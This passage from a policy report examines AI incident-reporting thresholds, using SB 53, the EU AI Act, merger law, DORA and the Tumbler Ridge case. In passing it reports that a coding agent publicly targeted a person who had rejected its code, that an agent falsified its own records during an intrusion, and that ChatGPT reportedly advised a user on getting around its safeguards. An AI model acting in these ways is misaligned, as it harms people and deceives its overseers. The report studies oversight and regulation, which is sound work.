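| State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | Met the test for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Serious near miss with limited actual harm |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
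| Coding agent that publicly targeted a person who had rejected its code | Alert | Signs of a wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmation that AI was involved |
| Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets | Discard | Military use was outside the scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a future school shooter | Discard | AI might have detected the danger but did not cause it |
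| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |

Five events led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The criteria worked best for events with a clear beginning, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI. They were less reliable when harm built up gradually or had been small so far. At Moltbook, for instance, security researchers took less than three minutes to reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses to prove its identity. The actual harm was limited, but criminals with the same access could have done much more.

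Gomez and colleagues chose the ten events to cover different kinds of risk, so the events are not a representative sample, and the result does not mean that the criteria detect half of all serious incidents. The two Russian cases also overlap, because they share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

The same team wrote the criteria, chose the events and judged the results, and no one outside the team decided beforehand which events should be escalated. The team acknowledges that other assessors might reach different conclusions. In a stronger test, people who had not written the criteria would apply them, and their answers would be compared with a list of events to escalate that a separate panel had agreed in advance.

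The ricin case also suggests a weakness in the order of the criteria. Helping someone make a chemical weapon would normally lead to immediate escalation, but the causation test comes first, and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An investigator might have settled that question by examining the suspects' chatbot conversations. Because the framework discards the case at the start, other governments have no reason to investigate it.

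### Small harms to a large number of people

In the deepfake case, thousands of people acting independently used Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to create sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group AI Forensics that Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 on their five-level severity scale, but they rate the whole pattern 4 or 5. A company that assessed each image separately could therefore conclude that nothing severe had happened.

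The chatbot case is harder to assess because it has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. They also mention reports of hospital admissions and deaths. Most of the individual conversations would fall below any reasonable severity threshold.

Some of the 500,000 people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the chatbot helpful, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a hundred of them, it would be harming about 5,000 people a week, but nobody can tell from the 0.07% figure whether the true share is higher or lower. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how these people would have fared without the chatbot. The Grok case doesn't have this problem,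 since the software plainly made the images.

Both cases led to escalation because the fourth criterion allowed Gomez and colleagues to assess related events together. However, they report that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each case scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores together. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't fit its categories well.

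Both escalations therefore depended on the assessors' judgement that the combined harm was severe. An official who applied the written scale strictly might have escalated neither case. This makes the result weaker evidence that the framework works, but it supports the broader finding that existing severity scales handle such harms badly.

Who the victims are can matter as much as how many there are. A chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis, and a sexualised image of a child is legally different from one of an adult. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers already try to identify younger or vulnerable users, but that severity scales don't use this information.

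### Four reasons why rules miss events

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that lead to under-detection. They base their conclusions about the EU AI Act and SB 53 on their reading of the two laws as they stood in April 2026. They assessed the ten events against their own criteria rather than the legal definitions.

Gomez and colleagues object first to rules that wait for confirmed harm. If a model helps someone design a biological weapon, the developer may see the conversation but never learn what the person did next. They would require early escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the outcome. International health rules already treat smallpox this way, requiring countries to report even a single case.

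SB 53's provision on stolen weights is an even clearer example than the paper suggests. The paper quotes it as covering theft that leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, but the enacted text does not mention property damage.

Another weakness is that the laws assess incidents one at a time. SB 53 counts only the deaths or losses from "a single incident" towards a catastrophe, and the EU AI Act has no procedure for combining related events. By contrast, EU financial rules require banks to group technology failures that have the same root cause.

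Thresholds can also be impractical to test because they are too vague, or because they are precise but very high. A developer can't tell from the EU's reference to "serious harm" to health what to look for in its logs. SB 53's figures of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion are clear, but a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, an example given by Gomez and colleagues, would fall far below both.

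Finally, reporting laws are designed for events, but some harms are continuous, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions". They cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to disempower the user, for example by weakening the person's own judgement. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but no single day in that period would have counted as the date of an incident.

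The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested has the same problem. Psychological harm from chatbots occurs in many countries all the time, so it always meets the criteria for international spread. If officials escalate it permanently, the label stops being informative, but if they never escalate it, they ignore a serious risk. Gomez and colleagues propose that officials watch for unusual changes in the rate of harm instead. Companies would then have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's figure currently covers users in crisis, while Anthropic's covers conversations that might weaken a person's independence.

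### Applying the laws to the same events

The ten events can also serve as a rough test of the laws. Even if SB 53 had been in force for all of them, none would clearly have been reportable. The espionage campaign, the exposed database and the coding agent are not known to have injured anyone. The deaths reported in the chatbot case did not involve stolen weights, and it would be hard to argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that is having an ordinary conversation. The deepfakes and the Russian campaigns don't resemble any of the law's four kinds of event.

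The EU's definition would probably include more of them. It covers any death that an AI system leads to, even indirectly, so a provider might have to report a suicide that followed months of conversation with its chatbot. The Grok images could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. In both cases, though, a company would have to accept that its product had contributed to the harm before concluding that it had to report.

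SB 53 did poorly partly because legislators wrote it to deal with catastrophes, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't cover propaganda or deepfakes. Its failure to cover the espionage campaign and the coding agent is more significant, because those incidents involved autonomous hacking and an agent acting against a person, which are close to the dangers the law describes.

This kind of test can include only events that somebody has discovered. Every case except the ricin one has an entry in the AI Incident Database, so nearly all had already attracted public attention. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and that the AI companies could not have found the pattern in their own data even if they had pooled it.

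## Recognising when events are classified downwards

An AI developer is usually the first to see a dangerous event because it holds the activity logs, conversations and monitoring alerts. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". Almost no one but developers can see the early warning signs, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report them. But the developer often can't see what harm followed, and the victims may not know that an AI system was involved.

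Reporting can also be expensive. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, it faced subpoenas, demands from 15 states and a lawsuit. Suppose a company expects a report to cost it $5 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being found out, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million adds an expected cost of $100,000. Even if discovery were certain, the penalty alone would be less than the cost of reporting.

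A company may still report an event because it expects a victim, an employee or a researcher to reveal it anyway. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed events that SB 53 probably did not require them to report. The incentive to stay silent is a good reason to check how companies classify events, but it is not evidence that any particular classification is dishonest.

### Ways to keep an event below the line

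Suppose a law requires a developer to report any event in which its AI costs other people more than $500,000, within 15 days of learning of it. A developer is trying out an AI agent at six clinics, and it deletes billing records at all of them. Restoring the records costs each clinic $120,000, or $720,000 in total.

The developer could call the deletions a test result, since the agent was still on trial. The label "test result" is often honest, because developers provoke failures on purpose to fix them. An inspector would ask for the test plan, check that it predates the event, and compare it with the network logs. If the plan covered only copies of the records and the agent deleted the originals, the label is hard to defend. "Near miss" would be accurate if backups had restored everything before the clinics lost any money. The inspector could confirm this from the backup logs and the clinics'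 invoices.

The developer could also record six events of $120,000 each, all below the reporting threshold. It might do this without intending to avoid a report, if six clinics phoned six support workers who each opened a ticket. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. An inspector would look for a common cause by comparing the model version, the agent's instructions and the repair in each case. If a single software change closed all six tickets, the engineers had evidently treated them as one problem. But a company might prefer to describe dozens of escapes as one incident if the law counts events instead of adding up losses.

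The developer could also dispute that the AI caused the loss. If a clerk at each clinic clicked "approve" before the deletion, the developer might blame human error. That may be right if the clerks understood what they were approving. To check, the inspector would want the wording of the approval request, the agent's activity log and the number of requests each clerk handled. A clerk who approved 300 actions an hour had little chance to consider any of them. The company's internal review also matters, especially if the company blamed the model there but blamed the clerks in its letter to the clinics.

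Finally, the developer could start counting its 15 days late, for example from the day its lawyers decided that the law applied instead of the day an engineer confirmed the deletions. Some delay is normal, because monitors can produce more alerts than staff can easily check. The inspector would ask for the times of the alert, the ticket and the first message to a lawyer. A ticket that nobody opened for six weeks suggests an overloaded team, but if staff spent that time holding meetings about it, that suggests the company already knew about the incident.

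The edit history of the event's severity rating helps in all of these cases because it shows who changed the rating, when, and what reason they gave. Sidhu and colleagues say investigators need organisational records like this, including approval and escalation routes, as well as technical logs. A manager who lowers an engineer's rating may simply know more about the event, but the change is more suspicious if it came just after a lawyer explained which ratings require a report.

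Missing or inconsistent logs are weaker evidence of dishonesty. Sidhu and colleagues warn that AI agents' memory systems may not keep enough detail for an investigation. Agents can also falsify records themselves, as OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face intrusion, so an inspector should compare an agent's log with records the agent could not edit.

### Patterns across many events

A single classification is often defensible, but a regulator with records of many events can look for patterns. Suppose a law requires companies to report events that affect 100 or more people, and the regulator obtains one company's complete internal log.

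| People affected | Events in the log | Events expected from the neighbouring bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 9 | – |
| 80–89 | 8 | – |
| 90–99 | 14 | about 7 |
| 100–109 | 2 | about 7 |
| 110–119 | 6 | – |
| 120–129 | 5 | – |

The log has twice as many events as expected just below the line and far fewer than expected just above it. Of the 16 events closest to the line, 14 fall below it. If each event were independently as likely to fall above the line as below it, the chance of 14 or more falling below would be about 1 in 480. A split of ten to six would prove very little, because ten or more would fall below almost a quarter of the time.

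A cluster of incidents just below a threshold can have an innocent cause. Staff may round their estimates of the number of people affected down to 90. Or the company may have an automatic shut-off that stops an agent once it has affected 95 people, which a regulator would want. The shut-off's records would show whether it had stopped the agents in these incidents.

The cluster is harder to explain innocently if it moves with the threshold. If legislators raised the threshold to 200 people and the cluster shifted from the 90s to the 190s, neither rounding nor an unchanged shut-off would explain the shift. A fall in the number of reports would not be suspicious in itself, since fewer events would qualify.

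A regulator can also compare similar companies. If two developers have 100 million users each and similar products, but one reports 24 incidents a year and the other reports 2, the second may be hiding incidents, or it may have a safer product or worse monitoring. Official counts can differ widely without dishonesty, as Scotland's and England's did for health incidents in 2024. To tell these explanations apart, the regulator could ask both developers to classify the same ten invented cases. If their answers matched, the difference in reports would probably come from their products or monitoring.

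The clustering test requires information that a reporting law does not normally provide. If the threshold is 100, a regulator that receives only reportable events can see a gap at 100–109 but not the excess at 90–99. It needs either the power to demand the internal log or another source that records smaller events.

### What happened when US mergers became exempt

Since 1976, US merger law has required companies to notify the antitrust authorities before completing a large merger. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for notification from $15 million to $50 million. It did not change the legal standard for blocking a merger, so the authorities could still challenge deals below the new threshold if they learned of them.

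In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann used this change to measure the effect of notification. He compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that required notification throughout, to account for general economic conditions. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers, because antitrust law mainly threatens companies that buy competitors. The data covered more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, and Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) gives the yearly averages.

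| Average per year | Newly exempt, before 2001 | Newly exempt, after 2001 | Still covered, before 2001 | Still covered, after 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |

Before the change, there were about 7.5 investigations for every 100 of the smaller mergers. Afterwards the rate was below one per 100, while the rate for the larger mergers stayed at 19 or 20. Part of the count for smaller mergers is an estimate, because Wollmann had the Justice Department's number of investigations into mergers without a notification but not the Federal Trade Commission's. He doubled the Justice Department's figure to cover both. An error in that estimate could not account for a fall this large.

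Wollmann estimates that the higher threshold also led to an extra 324 mergers between competitors each year, and he attributes essentially all of the increase to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The estimate falls to 235 without deals above $150 million, and to 241 without software companies. The extra mergers involved businesses with roughly $50 billion in revenue over ten years.

In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts Wollmann's study design but questions what it proves. Wollmann's industry categories are much broader than the markets in which companies compete, so some of the companies he treats as competitors may not have been rivals. Companies may also have made more small deals because these had become cheaper and less uncertain, which need not harm customers. Wollmann acknowledges that his results do not show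 whether the new threshold did more harm than good.

He answers part of this objection in his later research on kidney dialysis. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, dialysis mergers that were exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, and they reduced both local competition and the quality of care. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits and cost $10 million. This is strong evidence about dialysis, but it doesn't show how much harm exempt mergers did in other industries. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also links the 2001 change to a shift towards deals within the same industry, though the pattern differed sharply between goods and services.

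### Deals just below the notification line

Wollmann did not use the clustering test because negotiators like round numbers and Congress had set the threshold at one, $50 million. His data contained 293 deals at exactly that price, compared with five to ten in each of the nearest $100,000 bands, but such a cluster cannot show whether anyone was avoiding notification. He also thought manipulation was unlikely, because it is illegal for companies to adjust a deal's value to avoid notifying the authorities.

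The threshold for reporting US mergers has risen with national income since 2005. It was about $53 million that year and $57 million the next. These aren't round numbers, so few negotiators would settle on them by habit. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found about 40% more deals just below the thresholds than expected.

Contracts for acquisitions just below the line more often included payments that depended on later events, or extra benefits for the target's managers, such as jobs after the sale. Companies could have used these terms to negotiate a lower official value. Share prices, profit margins and product prices also rose for the buyers and their competitors, as would be expected if competition had weakened. A legal ban evidently did not eliminate the pattern that Wollmann had thought it would prevent, although the excess doesn't prove that any one deal was illegal.

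### How far the merger evidence applies to AI

The most relevant result for AI is that investigations of small mergers nearly stopped once notifications did, even though the authorities kept their power over these mergers. An AI regulator with broad powers to investigate could have the same problem if few events meet its reporting threshold. The increase in mergers between competitors also suggests that a developer below the threshold might both disclose less and take more risks, such as testing a dangerous model with weaker isolation.

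Companies plan mergers but seldom want AI incidents, so exempting incidents would not increase their number as directly as exempting mergers does. A merger also has a price in a contract, and a commercial database recorded thousands of exempt deals a year. An AI incident may have no agreed cost, and the only record of it may belong to the company that would have to report it.

The clustering test is also of little use for most current AI laws. SB 53's figures for a catastrophe are far above the harm in any event known to have involved loss of control of a frontier model, and the EU's definition of a serious incident contains no figures. The test would work better on the EU's threshold for training compute, if providers had to declare the compute of models on both sides of it. For individual incidents, inspectors will probably learn more from tickets and edit histories than from statistics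 until there are many more reports.

### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

Companies also set their own thresholds. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at her former school, and then herself.

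Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes OpenAI's criterion for reporting as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company concluded that the account did not meet it. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the account, and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States, so the only reporting threshold that applied was OpenAI's own.

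OpenAI described its changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that the criteria had become more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. Under the new approach, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems, and better detection of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

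The letter says the work with experts took place "several months ago" but not when the criteria changed, and Global News got no answer when it asked. The date matters because if OpenAI had relaxed the criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, including Van Rootselaar's. Solomon later asked OpenAI to recheck a year of flagged messages, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new rules.

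Outsiders can't easily judge how much the threshold moved. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so most of the change must lie in how staff apply those words. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Two hundred would be a large share of 400 serious cases but a tiny share of 40,000. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be more informative if they included the cases that reviewers decided not to refer.

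Those cases are also needed to judge the 2025 decision fairly, since it looks much worse in hindsight. If thousands of users had written similar messages and almost none had hurt anyone, referring them all would have sent the police to many harmless people. The decision would be much harder to defend if OpenAI had seen few accounts like this one.

### What the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could establish

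British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended contacting the police. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims.

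OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the company's request to keep all of the conversations sealed, but allowed narrow redactions of material such as weapon-making instructions (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

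Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

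The conversations also bear on whether the AI helped to cause the shooting. Gomez and colleagues assumed it had not when they discarded this case. The plaintiffs dispute this, and Corley called the chatbot's responses to Van Rootselaar "a central issue". According to CP24, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards. If the plaintiffs prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack, the case would be an AI incident as well as a missed warning.

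Deliberate downgrading is at most an allegation in the disputes over Tumbler Ridge, the Hugging Face intrusion and the RubyGems registry. No court has ruled on California's claim that OpenAI withheld incidents. Even if OpenAI's leaders overruled their safety staff in 2025, they may sincerely have believed that the account did not meet the criterion. To prove deliberate downgrading, a plaintiff would need evidence that the decision-makers thought the threshold had been met and acted as if it had not. If the Tumbler Ridge suits survive the motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can seek OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025, the most likely source of such evidence.

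## Setting and revising a threshold

A company has less freedom to put an event in a lower category if the law specifies facts that its engineers can observe. Rules in health, aviation and finance have done this for years, and drafters of AI rules can borrow from them. Each of the choices below covers events that a test of actual harm would miss, but each also has a drawback.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

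The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require governments to report any case, however mild, of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours. These questions can make an unlisted disease reportable, such as an unfamiliar pneumonia, as Covid-19 was at first.

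An AI law could copy both parts, with a short list of events that always require a report and a few questions for everything else. Gomez and colleagues took the idea for their immediate-escalation list from the health rules.

No test can confirm "loss of control" or "help with a biological weapon" the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox. If a developer's monitor flags 5,000 conversations about pathogens in a month, most of them probably come from students and researchers, and someone has to decide which ones count as help. The list should therefore contain events that can be verified from logs. For example, it should include "model weights copied to a computer outside the developer's control" rather than "a dangerous loss of control", because a company could argue for months about whether the second had happened.

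### Including near misses

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, requires states to investigate serious incidents as well as accidents. A "serious incident" here is an event that very nearly became an accident, such as a collision avoided by a sharp turn. In the EU AI Act, by contrast, the term covers only events that caused actual harm. Under Annex 13, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame.

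Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

The obvious drawback of counting near misses is the number of reports. Aircraft seldom come close to colliding, but a chatbot's filters block dangerous requests all day, and each block could count as a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff already have to check large numbers of alerts, and that this burden may grow as monitoring expands. The AI Incident Database's distinction between built-in and outside safeguards offers a workable limit. A law could require a near-miss report only if the model got past the developer's own safeguards and something else prevented the harm.

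Protection from blame also has a drawback. In the United States, pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. The regulator normally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, which gives individual pilots a strong reason to report. If an AI law gave a whole company the same protection, the company could file a short notice and escape the consequences of serious negligence. A safer rule would bar the regulator from using the notice as evidence but let it prove the same facts from other records.

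### Combining related events

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report major technology failures. Its thresholds are far lower than SB 53's and much more specific than the AI Act's. Gomez and colleagues list four of DORA's thresholds.

| Criterion | DORA's threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients affected | More than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients |
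| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Geographical spread | Two or more EU member states |
| Financial impact | More than €100,000 |

Under the delegated regulation that sets these figures, data losses and damage to the company's reputation also count. An incident is usually major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of the thresholds. A successful malicious intrusion into such a service can be enough by itself if it could lead to a loss of data. Suppose a bank's payment service fails for 30 hours in one country, affecting 3% of the bank's clients and costing it €150,000. The failure is major because it crosses the thresholds for duration and cost.

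The two figures for clients, 10% and 100,000, make the rule work for companies of different sizes. For a bank with 50,000 clients, the threshold is 10%, or 5,000 people. For a chatbot with 100 million users, 10% would be 10 million people, so the fixed figure of 100,000 would apply first.

Under DORA, a company must also report smaller incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months, and together meet the test for a major incident. Under a rule like this, the developer in the earlier example of the six clinics would have to add up the clinics' losses instead of filing six tickets. Because the shared cause only has to be apparent, the company can't wait for a complete investigation before it groups the events.

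Companies then have to look for patterns in small events, which DORA requires them to do every month. The rule also covers only what one company can see. The biased hiring tool affected 20 employers, and none of them would have found a second incident to combine with its own. For AI, the developer should therefore be required to look for these patterns, and the authority should group reports from different developers.

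Gomez and colleagues also propose grouping events that share a capability or a context, with a different time window for each. This would catch more patterns, but a broad category such as "can make realistic images" could combine thousands of unrelated events, so a drafter would do better to start by grouping events by technical cause.

### Reporting a change in a continuing harm

One of the four weaknesses that Gomez and colleagues found in current rules concerns harms that are continuous and never form a distinct event. They propose a method already used in finance, where banks compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

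For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously rather than in occasional studies, and then report any spike above the baseline, sustained increase or crossing of a fixed level. If regulators skip the first two steps, each developer will choose its own baseline and the results won't be comparable.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 70,000 of them show signs of a mental health crisis in a normal week. If the crises were independent of each other, chance would usually move that figure by less than 1%. A 2% rise would therefore be statistically clear but perhaps not worth a report. The regulator has to decide how large an increase matters, for example 10% above the baseline (77,000 users) for two weeks in a row.

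A baseline that is updated every month can also hide a slow rise. If the number rises by 2% a month and the company compares each month only with the one before, the change will never exceed a 10% tolerance, even though the number will be 27% higher after a year. A fixed baseline solves this problem, but the company must adjust it when the method of measurement changes. If a better detector finds 90% of cases instead of 80%, the count rises by an eighth even though users are no worse off. The company could run both detectors for a month to work out the adjustment.

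This method works better for large chatbots than for rare events. A developer with four intrusions in a year has no useful baseline and should report each one.

### Notices, questions and other channels

A law can require a short notice first and a full report later. DORA normally requires a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the company becomes aware of it. An update follows within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The 24-hour limit reduces the benefit of delaying a classification, although a company that first judged an incident minor gets another four hours if it reclassifies the incident as major.

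California's form is short, but it requires a company to explain why the event qualifies, and a company that is still unsure cannot do that in an early notice. A drafter could let the company say that an event "may qualify" and withdraw the notice later. Officials would then spend some of their time on events that turned out not to qualify.

A regulator with the power to do so can also ask about events below the threshold, as the EU's AI Office did with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A modest remedy would be to let the state read a random sample of each developer's internal incident log.

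The sample has to be fairly large. If officials read 200 entries from a log of 950 and find nothing important, up to about 1.5% of the entries, or 14 events, could still be important. Employees may also write fewer notes if they expect a regulator to read them, so the law would need to specify what the log must record.

Staff and victims can supply what the company leaves out. California already accepts reports from the public through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. These channels also bring in mistaken and malicious complaints, and most victims won't know that an AI agent was responsible. The law should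 at least require an office that invites such reports to read them, but California's law does not.

Finally, the law can set a date for reviewing its numbers. The UK reviewed its cyber thresholds in 2022, and US merger thresholds move with national income. An AI review should cover both the definition of an incident and the test for which models are covered, whether that test uses compute or an alternative. Frequent changes make companies rewrite their procedures and make annual totals hard to compare. A review every two years would be a reasonable compromise, with power to act sooner after an event like the Hugging Face intrusion.

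### The case against a lower threshold

Writing a notice takes little work, but finding out what happened may take a lot. A small developer might have to take engineers away from repairing a fault to reconstruct an agent's actions from thousands of log entries. If most of the reported events are harmless, the rule may make the product less safe while the engineers are busy.

A more serious objection is that a report can become evidence in a later lawsuit. A developer that reports 80 minor escapes looks worse than a competitor that never searched its logs. Companies may respond by keeping fewer records or sending every internal discussion through lawyers, which would make investigations harder.

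The reports can also do harm, because a government database of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service. New York will exempt its reports from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), but the exemption doesn't protect them from hackers. The first notice should leave out technical details that officials don't need immediately.

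The remaining objection is that officials will not be able to find the important reports. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a model of banks that must report suspected money laundering. A bank sees signs that a transaction may be criminal, but it is rarely certain. It pays a small cost for each report and risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. It will therefore report whenever

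probability of laundering × expected fine for not reporting > cost of a report

Suppose a report costs the bank $50. With an expected fine of $100,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being criminal. If the government raises the expected fine to $10 million, the bank reports anything above 1 in 200,000. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transaction. The government then learns no more than it would from the bank's raw data, and the bank has no reason to examine its customers carefully. Takáts found that evidence from the United States was consistent with the model, and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

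AI developers currently face nearly the opposite incentives, because a report can cost them more than SB 53's maximum penalty. But several of the reforms described above would make reporting cheaper and legally safer. If legislators combined them with very large fines for any omission, developers could protect themselves by reporting every alert, perhaps using their own models to write the notices. It would be better to reserve large fines for deliberate concealment and forgive reasonable mistakes about whether an event qualified. Charging a fee for near-miss reports would be a bad idea, because companies already gain little from making them.

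### When more reports are worth having

Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports a year, 10 of them important. It lowers the threshold and then receives 1,000 reports a year, 18 of them important. It has gained 8 important reports and 942 unimportant ones, and the share of reports that are important has fallen from 20% to 1.8%.

At UK officials' estimate of £54 per report, the extra 950 reports would cost companies about £51,000, or £6,400 for each of the 8 important ones. That is inexpensive if the reports prevent even one serious accident. A larger concern is that officials might not notice the 8 among the rest.

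If they have time to examine 100 reports thoroughly, under the old threshold they would examine all 50 and find all 10 important events. Under the new one, how many important events they find depends on how well they screen the reports first. They could put all the reports in one queue, or examine the 50 that meet the old threshold first and use the remaining time for the others.

| Quality of the first screening | Important events found, one queue | Important events found, old threshold first |
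|---|---|---|
| None; officials choose at random | about 2 | about 10 |
| Keeps 80% of important reports and 20% of trivial ones | about 7 | about 12 |
| Keeps 80% of important reports and 8% of trivial ones | about 14 | about 14 |

With one queue and poor screening, the regulator finds fewer important events than it did before the change. In the second row, for example, screening leaves 211 reports, about 14 of them important, and officials have time to examine fewer than half of the 211. A single queue is worthwhile only if the thorough examinations cover more than 10 of the 18 important events.

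If officials examine the old category first, they cannot do worse than before. This requires little more than a box on the form to mark whether the event meets the old definition. The regulator still needs staff to screen the 950 extra reports, which at 15 minutes each would take about 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. If the office can examine only 50 reports in total, it should hire someone before it lowers the threshold.

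The calculation also treats every report as separate. Even trivial reports can become useful when officials combine them, because ten notices about the same flaw may show a problem that none shows alone. Officials need a searchable database and common categories to do this, but they don't need to read each report closely.

### What California, New York and the EU are considering

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, is about how California should implement SB 53. Singer and colleagues say that early choices, including how to triage information about incidents and which companies the law should cover, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They advise California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to develop a system for verifying what companies say. They would trust developers to design their own safety practices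 but have public bodies check the results. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

The advice on information could mean more events or more detail about each one. The calculation above suggests that California should settle its triage method before widening the definition.

California is already moving towards a wider definition. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It specified that the new definition should cover recently reported events. The officials' recommendations include expanded incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety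 framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

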